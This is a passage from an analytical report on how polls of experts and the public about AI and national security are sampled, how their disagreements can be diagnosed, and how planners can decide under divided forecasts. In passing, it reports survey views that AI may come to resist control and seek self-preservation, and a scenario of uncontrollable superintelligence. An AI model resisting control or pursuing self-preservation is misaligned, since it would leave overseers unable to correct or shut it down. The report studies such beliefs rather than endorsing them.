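| People at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 90 percent |
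| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 60 percent |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 55 percent |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 50 percent |

A pollster could reasonably call any of these groups "AI experts". But people who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence have usually already decided that the technology is worth taking seriously.

### Superforecasters and the public

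AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.1 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Their estimates for AI-caused human extinction were 3 percent and 0.38 percent, respectively.

The two groups differ much less about the technology itself. In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and experts in 69 percent of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26 percent and more in 4 percent. Some gaps were large, though. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8 percent for the median superforecaster.

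The choice of experts probably explains part of the tournament's gap. LEAP's median expert later gave a 5 percent chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100, less than half the figure from the tournament's AI experts. Opinions could have changed in the years between, but the tournament also had only a small sample of experts, while LEAP's organisers tried to recruit prominent people from four fields.

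Experts and the public disagree most about the economy. The table shows results from surveys the Pew Research Center ran between August and October 2024.

| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56 percent | 17 percent |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 percent | 64 percent |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25 percent | 56 percent |
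| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 percent | 66 percent |

Concern about inaccurate information was 45 points higher than concern about job losses among the experts, but only 10 points higher among the public. The experts may worry less about jobs because they understand the technology better, or because they work in a growing field. Either way, a poll of AI researchers is likely to show less concern about the economic domain than a poll of the public.

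Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works to strengthen US competitiveness in AI, polled the public more directly about security. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and about 43 percent thought it very likely. Six in ten expected AI to improve American scientific research, but only 43 percent thought it would help the economy and 37 percent national security.

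Surveys of "the public" can also sample quite different groups. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how AI would affect the United States over 20 years. Among experts, 57.5 percent expected a positive effect, almost the same share as in the Pew survey. But 42 percent of LEAP's members of the public also expected one, compared with 17 percent of Pew's.

Opinion may have shifted in the 20 months between the surveys, and differences in the answer options may have contributed to the different results. The samples also differ. Pew recruits people by randomly sampling home addresses, while LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had worked hard on earlier research projects for an online platform. LEAP's organisers weight this panel to match the population's age, income, education and politics, but those weights can't correct for an unusual interest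 in forecasting.

Comparing groups in this way shows whether they differ but not why. To find out whether military officers judge AI differently because of their training, a researcher could run a survey experiment with officers and civilians. Everyone would read about an AI system that recommends a strike, and a random half would also read that a human approves each target. If human approval reassured the civilians but not the officers, one reason might be that officers know how little time a human has to check. A poll that only asked officers whether they trust AI would not reveal this difference.

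### Missing countries

Most or all of the respondents to the CFR and Institute for Security and Technology surveys were in North America, as were 67 percent of the experts in LEAP's first wave.

Brandt and Segal describe their respondents as voices from around the world, but only about seven of the 232 who gave demographic details were based in East Asia and the Pacific. South and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and Latin America each had at most two. The survey's results on how the Global South might benefit from AI therefore come almost entirely from people who live elsewhere.

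About 80 respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey were from the Global South, enough to show some differences from the other respondents. Aylward and colleagues report that 22 percent of the Global South group expected the United States to break up internally within ten years, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among those who expected a world war, 35 percent of that group thought it would start in the Middle East, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

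Even so, a different mix of countries would not have reversed the survey's main results on American and Chinese power. In the Global South group, 76 percent expected China to be the economic leader, as did 54 percent of the others. If each group had made up half the sample, the overall figure would have been 65 percent instead of 58. Most people in both groups expected this, so no mix of the two could have produced a majority against it. A different mix of ages could have reversed the CFR result, because its age groups were on opposite sides of 50 percent.

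That check works only for groups the pollster included. The Atlantic Council's respondents included one Chinese citizen, so nobody can use the survey to estimate what Chinese strategists think. This is a serious gap for questions about escalation between the United States and China, which depends on what both governments believe. Recruiting Chinese officers would help, but they might answer a foreign institute cautiously or repeat official policy. A Chinese institute that asked the same questions might get franker responses, though its respondents could also worry about who would see their answers.

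### Interest in AI risk

LEAP's organisers could partly check whether people worried about AI were more likely to take part, because they had information about everyone they invited. They looked at ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose members consider AI a grave danger. About 14 percent of invitees had such ties, compared with 28 percent of respondents, so invitees with these ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as the others.

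Murphy and colleagues then gave this group less weight, to match its share of the invitations, and the overall results barely changed. A small change is expected, because halving the group's share from 28 to 14 percent moves an average by only 14 percent of the gap between its members and everyone else. If members rated a risk 20 points higher than everyone else did, the average would fall by less than three points. A shift that small matters only when a result is close to a threshold, as the CFR majority was.

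Weighting also corrects only for traits the organisers measured. Among people without ties to the movement, those who find AI alarming or exciting may still have been keener to join. Employees of leading AI labs, who have the best view of frontier AI, made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, which may have left a more committed group.

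Weighting would not help much with the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. About 93 percent of its respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, which leaves roughly eight people who had not. If half of all national security officials have never worked on AI, those eight people's answers would have to count for half the result. Fixing this would require recruiting more officials from outside AI.

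The way a survey invites people affects who replies. Pew Research Center got very few completed surveys from its first invitations to AI experts. It then rewrote the invitations to stress the topic's importance, and tested offering a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people. The offer worked well enough that Pew extended it to everyone in the main survey. The two changes may have had opposite effects on the sample, because stressing the topic's importance appeals most to people who already care about it, while money can also attract people who don't.

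### Sponsors

Several organisations that pay for these polls have a position on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey of practitioners, wants the development of superintelligence banned for now. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped to fund LEAP and paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economy. It is a major funder of work on AI risk and has close ties to effective altruism. LEAP counts anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement as an effective altruist, so the Forecasting Research Institute's own staff would probably qualify.

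A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing which topics get questions, and its name on an invitation may attract people who agree with it and put off those who don't. Organisers could test whether the name has this effect by including it in a random half of the invitations and telling everyone else who the sponsor is before they start answering. If the two sets of invitations attracted different kinds of people, the sponsor's name would be the likely reason.

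When sponsors with different aims get the same result, it may suit them both, as with the British bombing estimates. For example, a group that wants to slow AI down and a group that wants the United States to adopt it faster can both use a finding that the public fears foreign AI attacks. Agreement between sponsors is more convincing when the result is awkward for at least one of them.

### When a small elite panel is enough

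Organisers of elite polls can reply that they never set out to represent all experts. Brandt and Segal say their respondents captured expert expectations but were not a statistically representative sample, and Murphy and colleagues sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. This is a good defence if the aim is to learn what influential people believe.

A very small panel can be close to a complete count. Suppose 30 officials will decide whether to use AI in nuclear warning systems, and 20 of them answer a poll. If 15 of the 20 are opposed, at least half of all 30 are opposed, whatever the other ten think.

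The defence is stronger for some polls than others. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 87 percent of respondents had served in government, though not all of them still do. In the CFR survey, only 12 percent of those who gave details worked for a national government, 33 percent were in the general private sector and 41 percent were 65 or older. Many of these people may advise governments, but few are likely to be running one in 2035. The youngest age group is probably a better guide to what the decision-makers of 2035 believe, and it was also the most inclined to expect concentration.

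### What a report should disclose

Readers can do most of these checks themselves if the organisers publish a few facts about the sample.

- Organisers should explain how they built the invitation list. Pew Research Center named all 21 conferences it drew on, and reported that it identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.
- They should say how many people they invited and how the respondents differed from the rest, as LEAP's organisers did.
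- They should break down the main results by age, gender, country, employer and involvement with AI, with the number of people in each group. Without CFR's age figures, nobody outside could have tested its majority.
- They should recalculate close results with at least one other plausible mix of respondents.
- They should name the sponsor, say who chose the questions, and publish the text of the invitation.
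- They should describe the sample plainly. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), which reports the views of about 250 experts, calls its own survey "nonscientific" because the sample was not random.

A margin of error doesn't replace checking who was asked. Pew gives a margin of 3.1 points for its AI experts but says the results represent only the people who responded. About one in eight of the people Pew invited took part, and the margin can't show how the rest would have answered because it only accounts for chance.

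Security officials may have good reason to object to detailed breakdowns. In a survey of 111 people, a line for serving Air Force officers aged 50 to 64 might describe one person, and colleagues could then work out that person's answers. Organisers can avoid this by publishing age, employer and country separately and by merging very small groups. They can also run the detailed breakdowns privately and report whether any would reverse a main result.

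## Finding what the disagreement is about

Experts can disagree even when they all answer the same well-worded question and the panel has a sensible mix. The disagreement may be about meaning, fact or value, and a planner can use a test question to find out which.

| Kind | Question to put to both sides | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | If you both used the same written definition, would you still disagree? | One expert says a country "has" frontier AI if it can run a downloaded model, another only if it can train its own | An agreed definition |
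| Fact | What could you both observe, by a set date, that would bring your forecasts closer? | Whether more than ten developers will be training frontier models in 2035 | Evidence, if it comes in time |
| Value | If you both accepted the same forecast, would you still recommend different things? | Whether faster warning of an attack is worth a small added risk of accidental war | A decision by someone entitled to make it |

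The best first step is to ask what each expert means. One analyst might say AI will transform land warfare by 2030 and another that it won't. If both define "transform" as "most brigades let software choose targets", each might put the chance at 20 percent. If they still want different budgets, they probably disagree about some other fact or have different values.

### Own uncertainty and disagreement

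Some of the spread in a panel's forecasts isn't disagreement at all. If every expert said that anywhere from 2 to 20 developers might be building frontier AI in 2035, they would agree perfectly and still be very unsure. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

Y is the outcome, and I is an expert picked at random. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures how unsure they are on average. The second term is the variance of their mean forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. Here is an example with three invented experts.

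| Expert | Expected number of developers | Standard deviation | Own variance | Squared distance from the group mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 25 | 16 |
| Average | 8 | | 14 | 14 |

Half of the total variance of 28 comes from differences between the three experts' estimates, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the three debated until they all expected 8 developers, but none became any surer, the variance would fall to 14. The standard deviation would fall by less than a third, from 5.3 to 3.7.

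LEAP's experts resemble this example. Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty made up 49 percent of the variation in their forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up 51 percent. For the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, disagreement rose from 35 percent of the variation in forecasts for 2025 to 47 percent for 2030. Among members of the public, disagreement made up 63 percent of the variation in forecasts.

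In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economy, each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in forecasts. Economists all start from the same long record of growth figures, which probably makes their central forecasts more alike, but nobody has a similar record for AI at work.

The institute also split the economists' disagreement into a part about how fast AI will progress and a part about what capable AI will do to the economy. For growth in 2030, AI progress accounted for 0.3 percent of the total variation and economic effects for 16.1 percent. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the AI, not the economics.

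The institute got its result because the economists' median growth forecasts for moderate and rapid progress were close, at 2.6 and 3.3 percent a year. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of about 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But moving 13 points of probability from moderate to rapid progress adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 20 percent a year, the same move would add more than two points. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes such people. The institute also acknowledges that economists may have pictured different systems when they read "rapid", in which case some of the dispute about economics is about AI.

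Most of the polls on war and influence collected single answers without ranges, so nobody can split their results this way.

### Four disputes about facts

The dispute about speed is mainly between the heads of AI companies and other experts. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. LEAP panellists with fast forecasts noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing four- to tenfold a year, and expected AI to speed up its own development. Those with slow forecasts expected energy and training data to run short, or thought AI would need a fundamentally new design. Fast forecasts have been more accurate so far in mathematics and coding. Those who expect slower progress can reply that problems in these fields have clear right answers, unlike much of a general's work.

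Many security officials think adoption matters more than speed. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, drew on interviews with 18 senior figures, mostly from American defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons institutions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the interviewers that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the forces assimilate it. A LEAP panellist said that bottlenecks matter more as everything around them speeds up, as a narrow canal does when trade grows.

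The best argument for fast adoption is that individuals have already adopted AI quickly. About one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. Capable AI could also help fit itself into an organisation. Another LEAP panellist who expected slow change conceded something similar, that the barriers would hold at least until strong artificial general intelligence arrived. So people who disagree about adoption may really be disagreeing about speed.

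The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents split almost evenly on whether frontier AI will concentrate or diffuse. The case for concentration rests on cost. Pruet and colleagues point out that the first developers to reach important thresholds were those that spent enormous sums on computing. Models also tend to improve in mathematics, coding and writing together, so a developer that leads in one usually leads in several. If the next thresholds need far more computing, perhaps only the United States and China will reach them.

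In the cyber defence plan it announced in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI also argued that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source models improve. Both arguments can be right, since the leaders can stay ahead while everyone else gets the same abilities a year later. The dispute is therefore partly about meaning. A planner who fears a rival with better strategy needs to know who is at the frontier, while one who fears ransomware gangs needs to know how far behind it the gangs are.

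OpenAI notes that the AI that helps defenders find and fix flaws also helps attackers work on a larger scale. Most of the practitioners' cyber group accepted that attackers have the advantage in the near term, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to install fixes everywhere. The argument for defenders is that software companies can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. OpenAI's plan to give more defenders access to AI tools depends on their being able to use this kind of advantage. Both sides could agree to track whether the time to install a fix falls faster than the time to build an attack. They may also be thinking of different years, since attackers could gain first against old systems and defenders could gain later, as organisations replace those systems.

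### Wide adoption or an early lead

None of those four disputes settles which domain matters most. That depends on how a country turns AI into power.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, by adopting them widely. These technologies raise productivity only once many different industries use them, which takes decades. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, even if others invented them. The more familiar theory, which Ding thinks is wrong for these technologies, is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and keeping the profits.

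Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who helped spread machine tools across far more of its industry, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of electronics but never overtook the United States, which used computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern, the economic domain would come first, and a government should worry less about having the best lab than about whether its hospitals, factories and small firms have people who can use AI.

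Three cases is a small sample, and wealth isn't the same as military power. The Soviet Union matched American nuclear forces with a much smaller economy. AI might also break the pattern by doing some of the skilled work that used to limit how fast a technology spread.

The rival view is that a small early lead could be decisive. Pruet and colleagues attribute this view to the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. To explain when it would hold, they imagine two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. If AI improves gradually with more computing, the weaker country loses little by waiting and a lot by attacking. If AI's abilities jump suddenly, the weaker country may expect so much harm later that attacking now looks better than waiting.

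Their example of a jump is military planning. Suppose a supply route is a trap, but a planner can only tell by looking at least 12 moves ahead. Software that improves from 8 moves to 11 still falls into the trap, while software that reaches 12 avoids it. A modest lead in computing could therefore matter enormously near that threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. They also describe "spiky" AI, extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cyber, which could give a country a decisive cyber lead even if AI in general improved slowly.

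The two views also concern different timescales. In the economists' forecasts, rapid AI progress adds about a percentage point to annual growth. A country that grew a point faster than an equal rival would be about 10 percent richer after ten years and 27 percent richer after 25. Wide adoption can therefore decide the balance of power only if nothing irreversible happens first. A planner who expects rivals to catch up within months, before the leader can do lasting damage, should put the economy first, but military and cyber power come first if the leader could disable a rival's forces in that time.

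Pruet and colleagues say many developers are close behind the leaders, which supports Ding's view. But even a short lead could matter in cyber, where an attack might take only days.

### The questions OpenAI says are open

Pruet and colleagues examine one technical question in detail for each of three ways in which AI could affect relations between states.

| Area | Open question | What depends on it |
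|---|---|---|
| Force and deterrence | How much will AI speed up militarily important science? | Whether weapons ordered now will still work as planned |
| National resources | Does an advantage in AI computing bring an advantage in national power? | Whether smaller countries can keep up |
| Understanding rivals | Will AI shorten the time a state can keep a secret? | Whether military plans and weapon designs stay protected |

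In one scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them, so better sensors could make war more likely even though detecting submarines sounds defensive.

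Experts disagree about whether AI can realistically speed up science by a large factor. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if researchers keep using a wrong theory because it makes good predictions. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues called it an open question whether AI could make truly novel discoveries. The Navier–Stokes solution seven months later largely answered that question for mathematics, but not for fields that depend on slow physical experiments.

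A capable AI system might expose secrets without stealing them. It might work out what ministers probably said in private from patterns in their public behaviour. It might also rediscover a hidden technique, as outside researchers did when they published public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had invented years earlier and kept secret. Few of the practitioners ranked this danger among their top three.

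OpenAI has an interest in these answers. All four authors work there, and one of them, Josh Achiam, is its chief futurist, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. The company also has an agreement to supply the Department of War, and it lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among the uses it rules out. One of the 18 interviewees is OpenAI's chief economist. Another, the retired general Jack Shanahan, co-wrote the foreword to the practitioners' survey, so the interviews and the survey aren't fully independent.

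The interviewees often described adoption as decisive, but the paper lists only technical questions. Pruet and colleagues say they chose these because AI companies are best placed to help answer them. The questions still look like real ones, and the paper does not claim to know the answers. However, the list leaves out AI's effects on human perception and trust, so a planner can't use it to compare propaganda with weapons.

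The security analyst Robbin Laird called the paper a possible landmark in a commentary also titled *AI and International Security* (2026). He said the interviewees included former Secretaries of Defense, but the paper's acknowledgements don't list any.

Pruet and colleagues also suggest that the dispute about speed matters less than people think. They argue that much of it is now about whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and that security institutions change too slowly to be ready in either case. That is a good reason to start preparing now, but a navy choosing between a quick repair and a new class of ship still needs to know which timeline is right.

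### Two attempts to explain the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a debate between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The institute wanted to know why such groups had differed so much in its earlier tournament. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the project in a journal article, published a year after the institute's own report.

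Participants exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about one point of the remaining 20-point gap.

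The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the longer term and about how to judge a claim with no precedent. Their expectations for the next few years were fairly similar. Both groups had spent weeks on the other side's arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain much of the disagreement. Sceptics gave more weight to how rarely predictions of disaster come true and how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group thought such history would be a poor guide once AI was more capable than humans.

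In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed out that some sceptics still saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. Much of the dispute may therefore be about timing. But the 1,000-year question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being, so the broader definition probably explains some of the agreement.

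The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The debate also took place before most of the recent progress in AI, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), tested whether reading an argument changes minds. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Its 111 respondents, out of about 1,090 people invited, had experience or training in machine learning. They rated nine statements, read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

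That is weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which is a weak test of whether people will change a view they may have held for years.

Field's main finding was that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may come to resist control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. For example, 41 percent of people less familiar with "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term well.

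Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the correlations are too weak to support much of this. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The abstract also overstates the gap in knowledge. It reports that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 percent is the share who knew it fairly well or better, and 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

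Some of the disagreement was probably about what the terms meant. Before the reading, 42 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent agreed with both. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require general intelligence. One respondent listed fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons as slower dangers that people overlook.

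### How much risk to accept

Field also asked when we should build artificial general intelligence, which is partly a question of value. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the claim that we can always turn AI off an average rating of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. People may want AI sooner because they think it is controllable, or they may believe it is controllable because they want it. The survey doesn't show which, but a planner can find out by asking both groups what they would do if they accepted the same forecast.

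Suppose an AI warning system would cut the chance of a successful surprise attack by four percentage points and raise the chance of an accidental war by one. Two generals who accept both numbers can still disagree about buying it. A general who thinks an accidental war would be more than four times as bad as a successful surprise attack should reject the system, while one who thinks it would be less than four times as bad should buy it. A better forecast could change either number, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement about how much worse one disaster is than the other.

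None of the polls isolates risk tolerance this cleanly. The Institute for Security and Technology's question about tolerable risk came closest, but it also involved American leadership in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economy offers indirect evidence. Economists and the public made similar growth forecasts, but the public was far more likely to support a federal job guarantee. Economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies they considered. They may have valued that increase less than the public did, or expected costs that the survey didn't measure, so the gap can't be attributed to values alone.

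Experts have no special authority on this kind of question. An engineer may know best how often a warning system will fail, but elected leaders have to decide how many failures a country should accept. They also have to decide while the facts are unsettled, and waiting is also risky. A navy that puts off replacing its submarines until there is proof that AI can find them will save money if the proof never comes, but will have no replacement ready if it does.

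## Planning when experts are divided

A planner can't wait for experts to agree before setting a budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents split 46 to 54 on whether a few actors or dozens will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and the best way to spend the money depends on which group is right. Such a poll can still guide the decision if the planner writes down what each option would achieve in either case.

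### Three policies and two futures

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend over ten years. It could spend it all on bargaining with the few states and companies at the frontier of AI, which means paying for intelligence on their labs, treaty inspectors and forces to deter them. It could spend it all on hardening the country, by fixing software in hospitals and water systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Or it could split the money between the two.

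The payoffs below are invented scores, and higher is better. Bargaining works well with two or three parties and badly with dozens. Hardening works best against many moderately capable attackers, and less well against one great power with far better AI.

| Policy | Few builders | Many builders | Expected payoff at 46 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 90 | 20 | 52.2 |
| Harden | 40 | 80 | **61.6** |
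| Mix | 65 | 55 | 59.6 |

The last column shows the average payoff, weighted by the probability of each future and assuming a 46 percent chance of few builders. Harden has the highest average of the three, at 0.46 × 40 + 0.54 × 80 = 61.6.

To find where the choice changes, call the probability of few builders p. The expected payoffs are then:

- Bargain: 20 + 70p
- Harden: 80 − 40p
- Mix: 55 + 10p

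Harden is the best option when p is below 50 percent, Mix when p is between 50 and about 58 percent, and Bargain when p is higher. With the younger panel imagined earlier, in which 52 percent expected concentration, the government would have switched from Harden to Mix.

Under another rule, the planner ignores probabilities and compares policies by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. The planner picks the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

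| Policy | Regret with few builders | Regret with many builders | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Harden | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mix | 25 | 25 | **25** |

This rule chooses Mix, which is never the best policy in either future but is never very far behind.

### From a share to a probability

The 46 percent is a share of respondents, and using it as a probability assumes that everyone is certain. If people in both camps were 80 percent sure of their own forecast, the average probability of few builders would be 0.46 × 80 + 0.54 × 20 = 47.6 percent, which is close to 46. But one camp may be surer than the other. If the concentration camp were 90 percent sure and the diffusion camp 70 percent, the average would be 57.6 percent. If those confidence levels were reversed, it would be 37.6 percent.

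Brandt and Segal don't report confidence separately for each camp, so the same poll could support either Harden or Mix. It is harder to reconcile with Bargain, which requires a probability above 58 percent. A planner who accepts these payoffs can therefore use a divided poll to narrow the choice to Harden or Mix.

### When each rule is sensible

Choosing by expected payoff works best for decisions that a government makes often and can recover from if they go wrong. An agency that funds fifty small projects a year can let the successes offset the failures. The probabilities also need some basis in evidence.

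The regret rule is more useful for a single large choice when nobody trusts the probabilities. It can also help a cabinet split between the two camps, because the country won't be badly unprepared whichever camp is right. But the rule ignores evidence about which future is more likely, even when that evidence is good. If new facts cut the chance of few builders to 2 percent, following the rule would still mean choosing Mix, with an expected payoff of 55.2, over Harden, with 79.2.

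Unrealistic payoffs can mislead a planner under either rule. Suppose Bargain were really worth 40 points in a world of many builders, because treaty inspectors could also catch smaller labs. Its expected payoff at 46 percent would rise to 63, the highest of the three.

The regret rule has an odder weakness. Its answer may change when someone adds an option nobody can carry out. Suppose an adviser adds a worldwide inspection system and gives it 20 points with few builders and a wildly optimistic 130 with many. This raises the regret of every other policy in the second future. Mix's largest regret rises to 75 while Harden's stays at 50, so the rule switches to Harden, even though the expected payoffs of the original three policies haven't changed. A planner should therefore remove impossible options before calculating regrets. The planner should also ask people from both camps to fill in the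 table separately, to see which numbers they dispute.

### Averaging the futures

A treaty for ten members, based on the average slider position, would suit neither of the futures the two camps expect. If it scored 45 points with few builders and 35 with many, Mix would score higher in both cases. Averaging the experts' probabilities avoids this mistake because it keeps both futures in the calculation.

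Averaging probabilities works best when the forecasters know roughly the same things and make random errors, which cancel out. Tetlock and colleagues explain that when forecasters hold different information, a method that estimates how much each person has learned can do better. In their data on forecasts of 5 to 25 years, both methods beat most individual forecasters. Two clusters at opposite ends of a scale don't look much like random error, so it is worth asking each camp what it knows before averaging.

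### Scenarios are not equally likely

The opposite mistake is to give every view the same weight. Scenario exercises make this tempting because they present several futures without assigning them probabilities.

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five futures for 2030 that the group considered, which they built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

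| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls but becomes easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of human level and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
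| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these scenarios to highlight neglected dangers, and they ask readers to set likelihood aside and consider "What if they occurred?" That is a good way to find gaps in a plan. But three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030, so a planner who gave each a 20 percent chance would be assuming a 60 percent chance of it. If the organisers had combined the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence into one, weighting the scenarios equally would have given 50 percent.

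Events can also make a scenario less likely. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. In one of them, Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026 and investors have lost interest. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with that scenario, so Plateau should now get much less weight than when the think tank wrote it.

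Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommend in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that policymakers choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. This account of the essay comes from a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research centre.

A plan that consisted only of hardening, for example, would fail such a test. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, people strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers overwhelm small companies and local governments. A country that had already fixed its weakest systems would do much better. In another ending, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them, and secure water systems would do little about that.

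### Spend first on what helps either way

Governments can fund some measures that are useful whichever camp is right. Contingency plans are among the cheapest. Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the government should have plans ready for a loss of control over AI or a surprise Chinese breakthrough. Mitre also wanted officials to experiment with the strongest models themselves. Staff who understand the models would be valuable both in a treaty negotiation and on a hospital's security team.

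Being useful in every future is still a weak test, because almost any spending passes it. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that preparing for every scenario means giving something up, and that hedging matters less as one scenario becomes more probable. In the worked example, choosing Mix means giving up 25 points whichever future occurs.

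### Delay what cannot be undone

Decisions that are hard to reverse deserve more delay. A government can cancel a research grant next year, but it can't recall the copies once it has published the files needed to run a powerful AI model. Governments can often divide such decisions into stages, for instance by training ten treaty inspectors and testing their methods before deciding whether to hire 500.

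If waiting revealed which future was coming, the government could pick Bargain or Harden accordingly. Based on the payoff table, it would then expect 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 80 = 84.6 points, 23 more than it expects from choosing Harden now.

Real evidence is less reliable. If it pointed to the correct future 80 percent of the time, the gain would fall to about 12 points, and at 70 percent reliability to about 6. If two years of delay meant a loss of 10 points because the country would be less protected in the meantime, waiting would be worthwhile at 80 percent reliability but not at 70.

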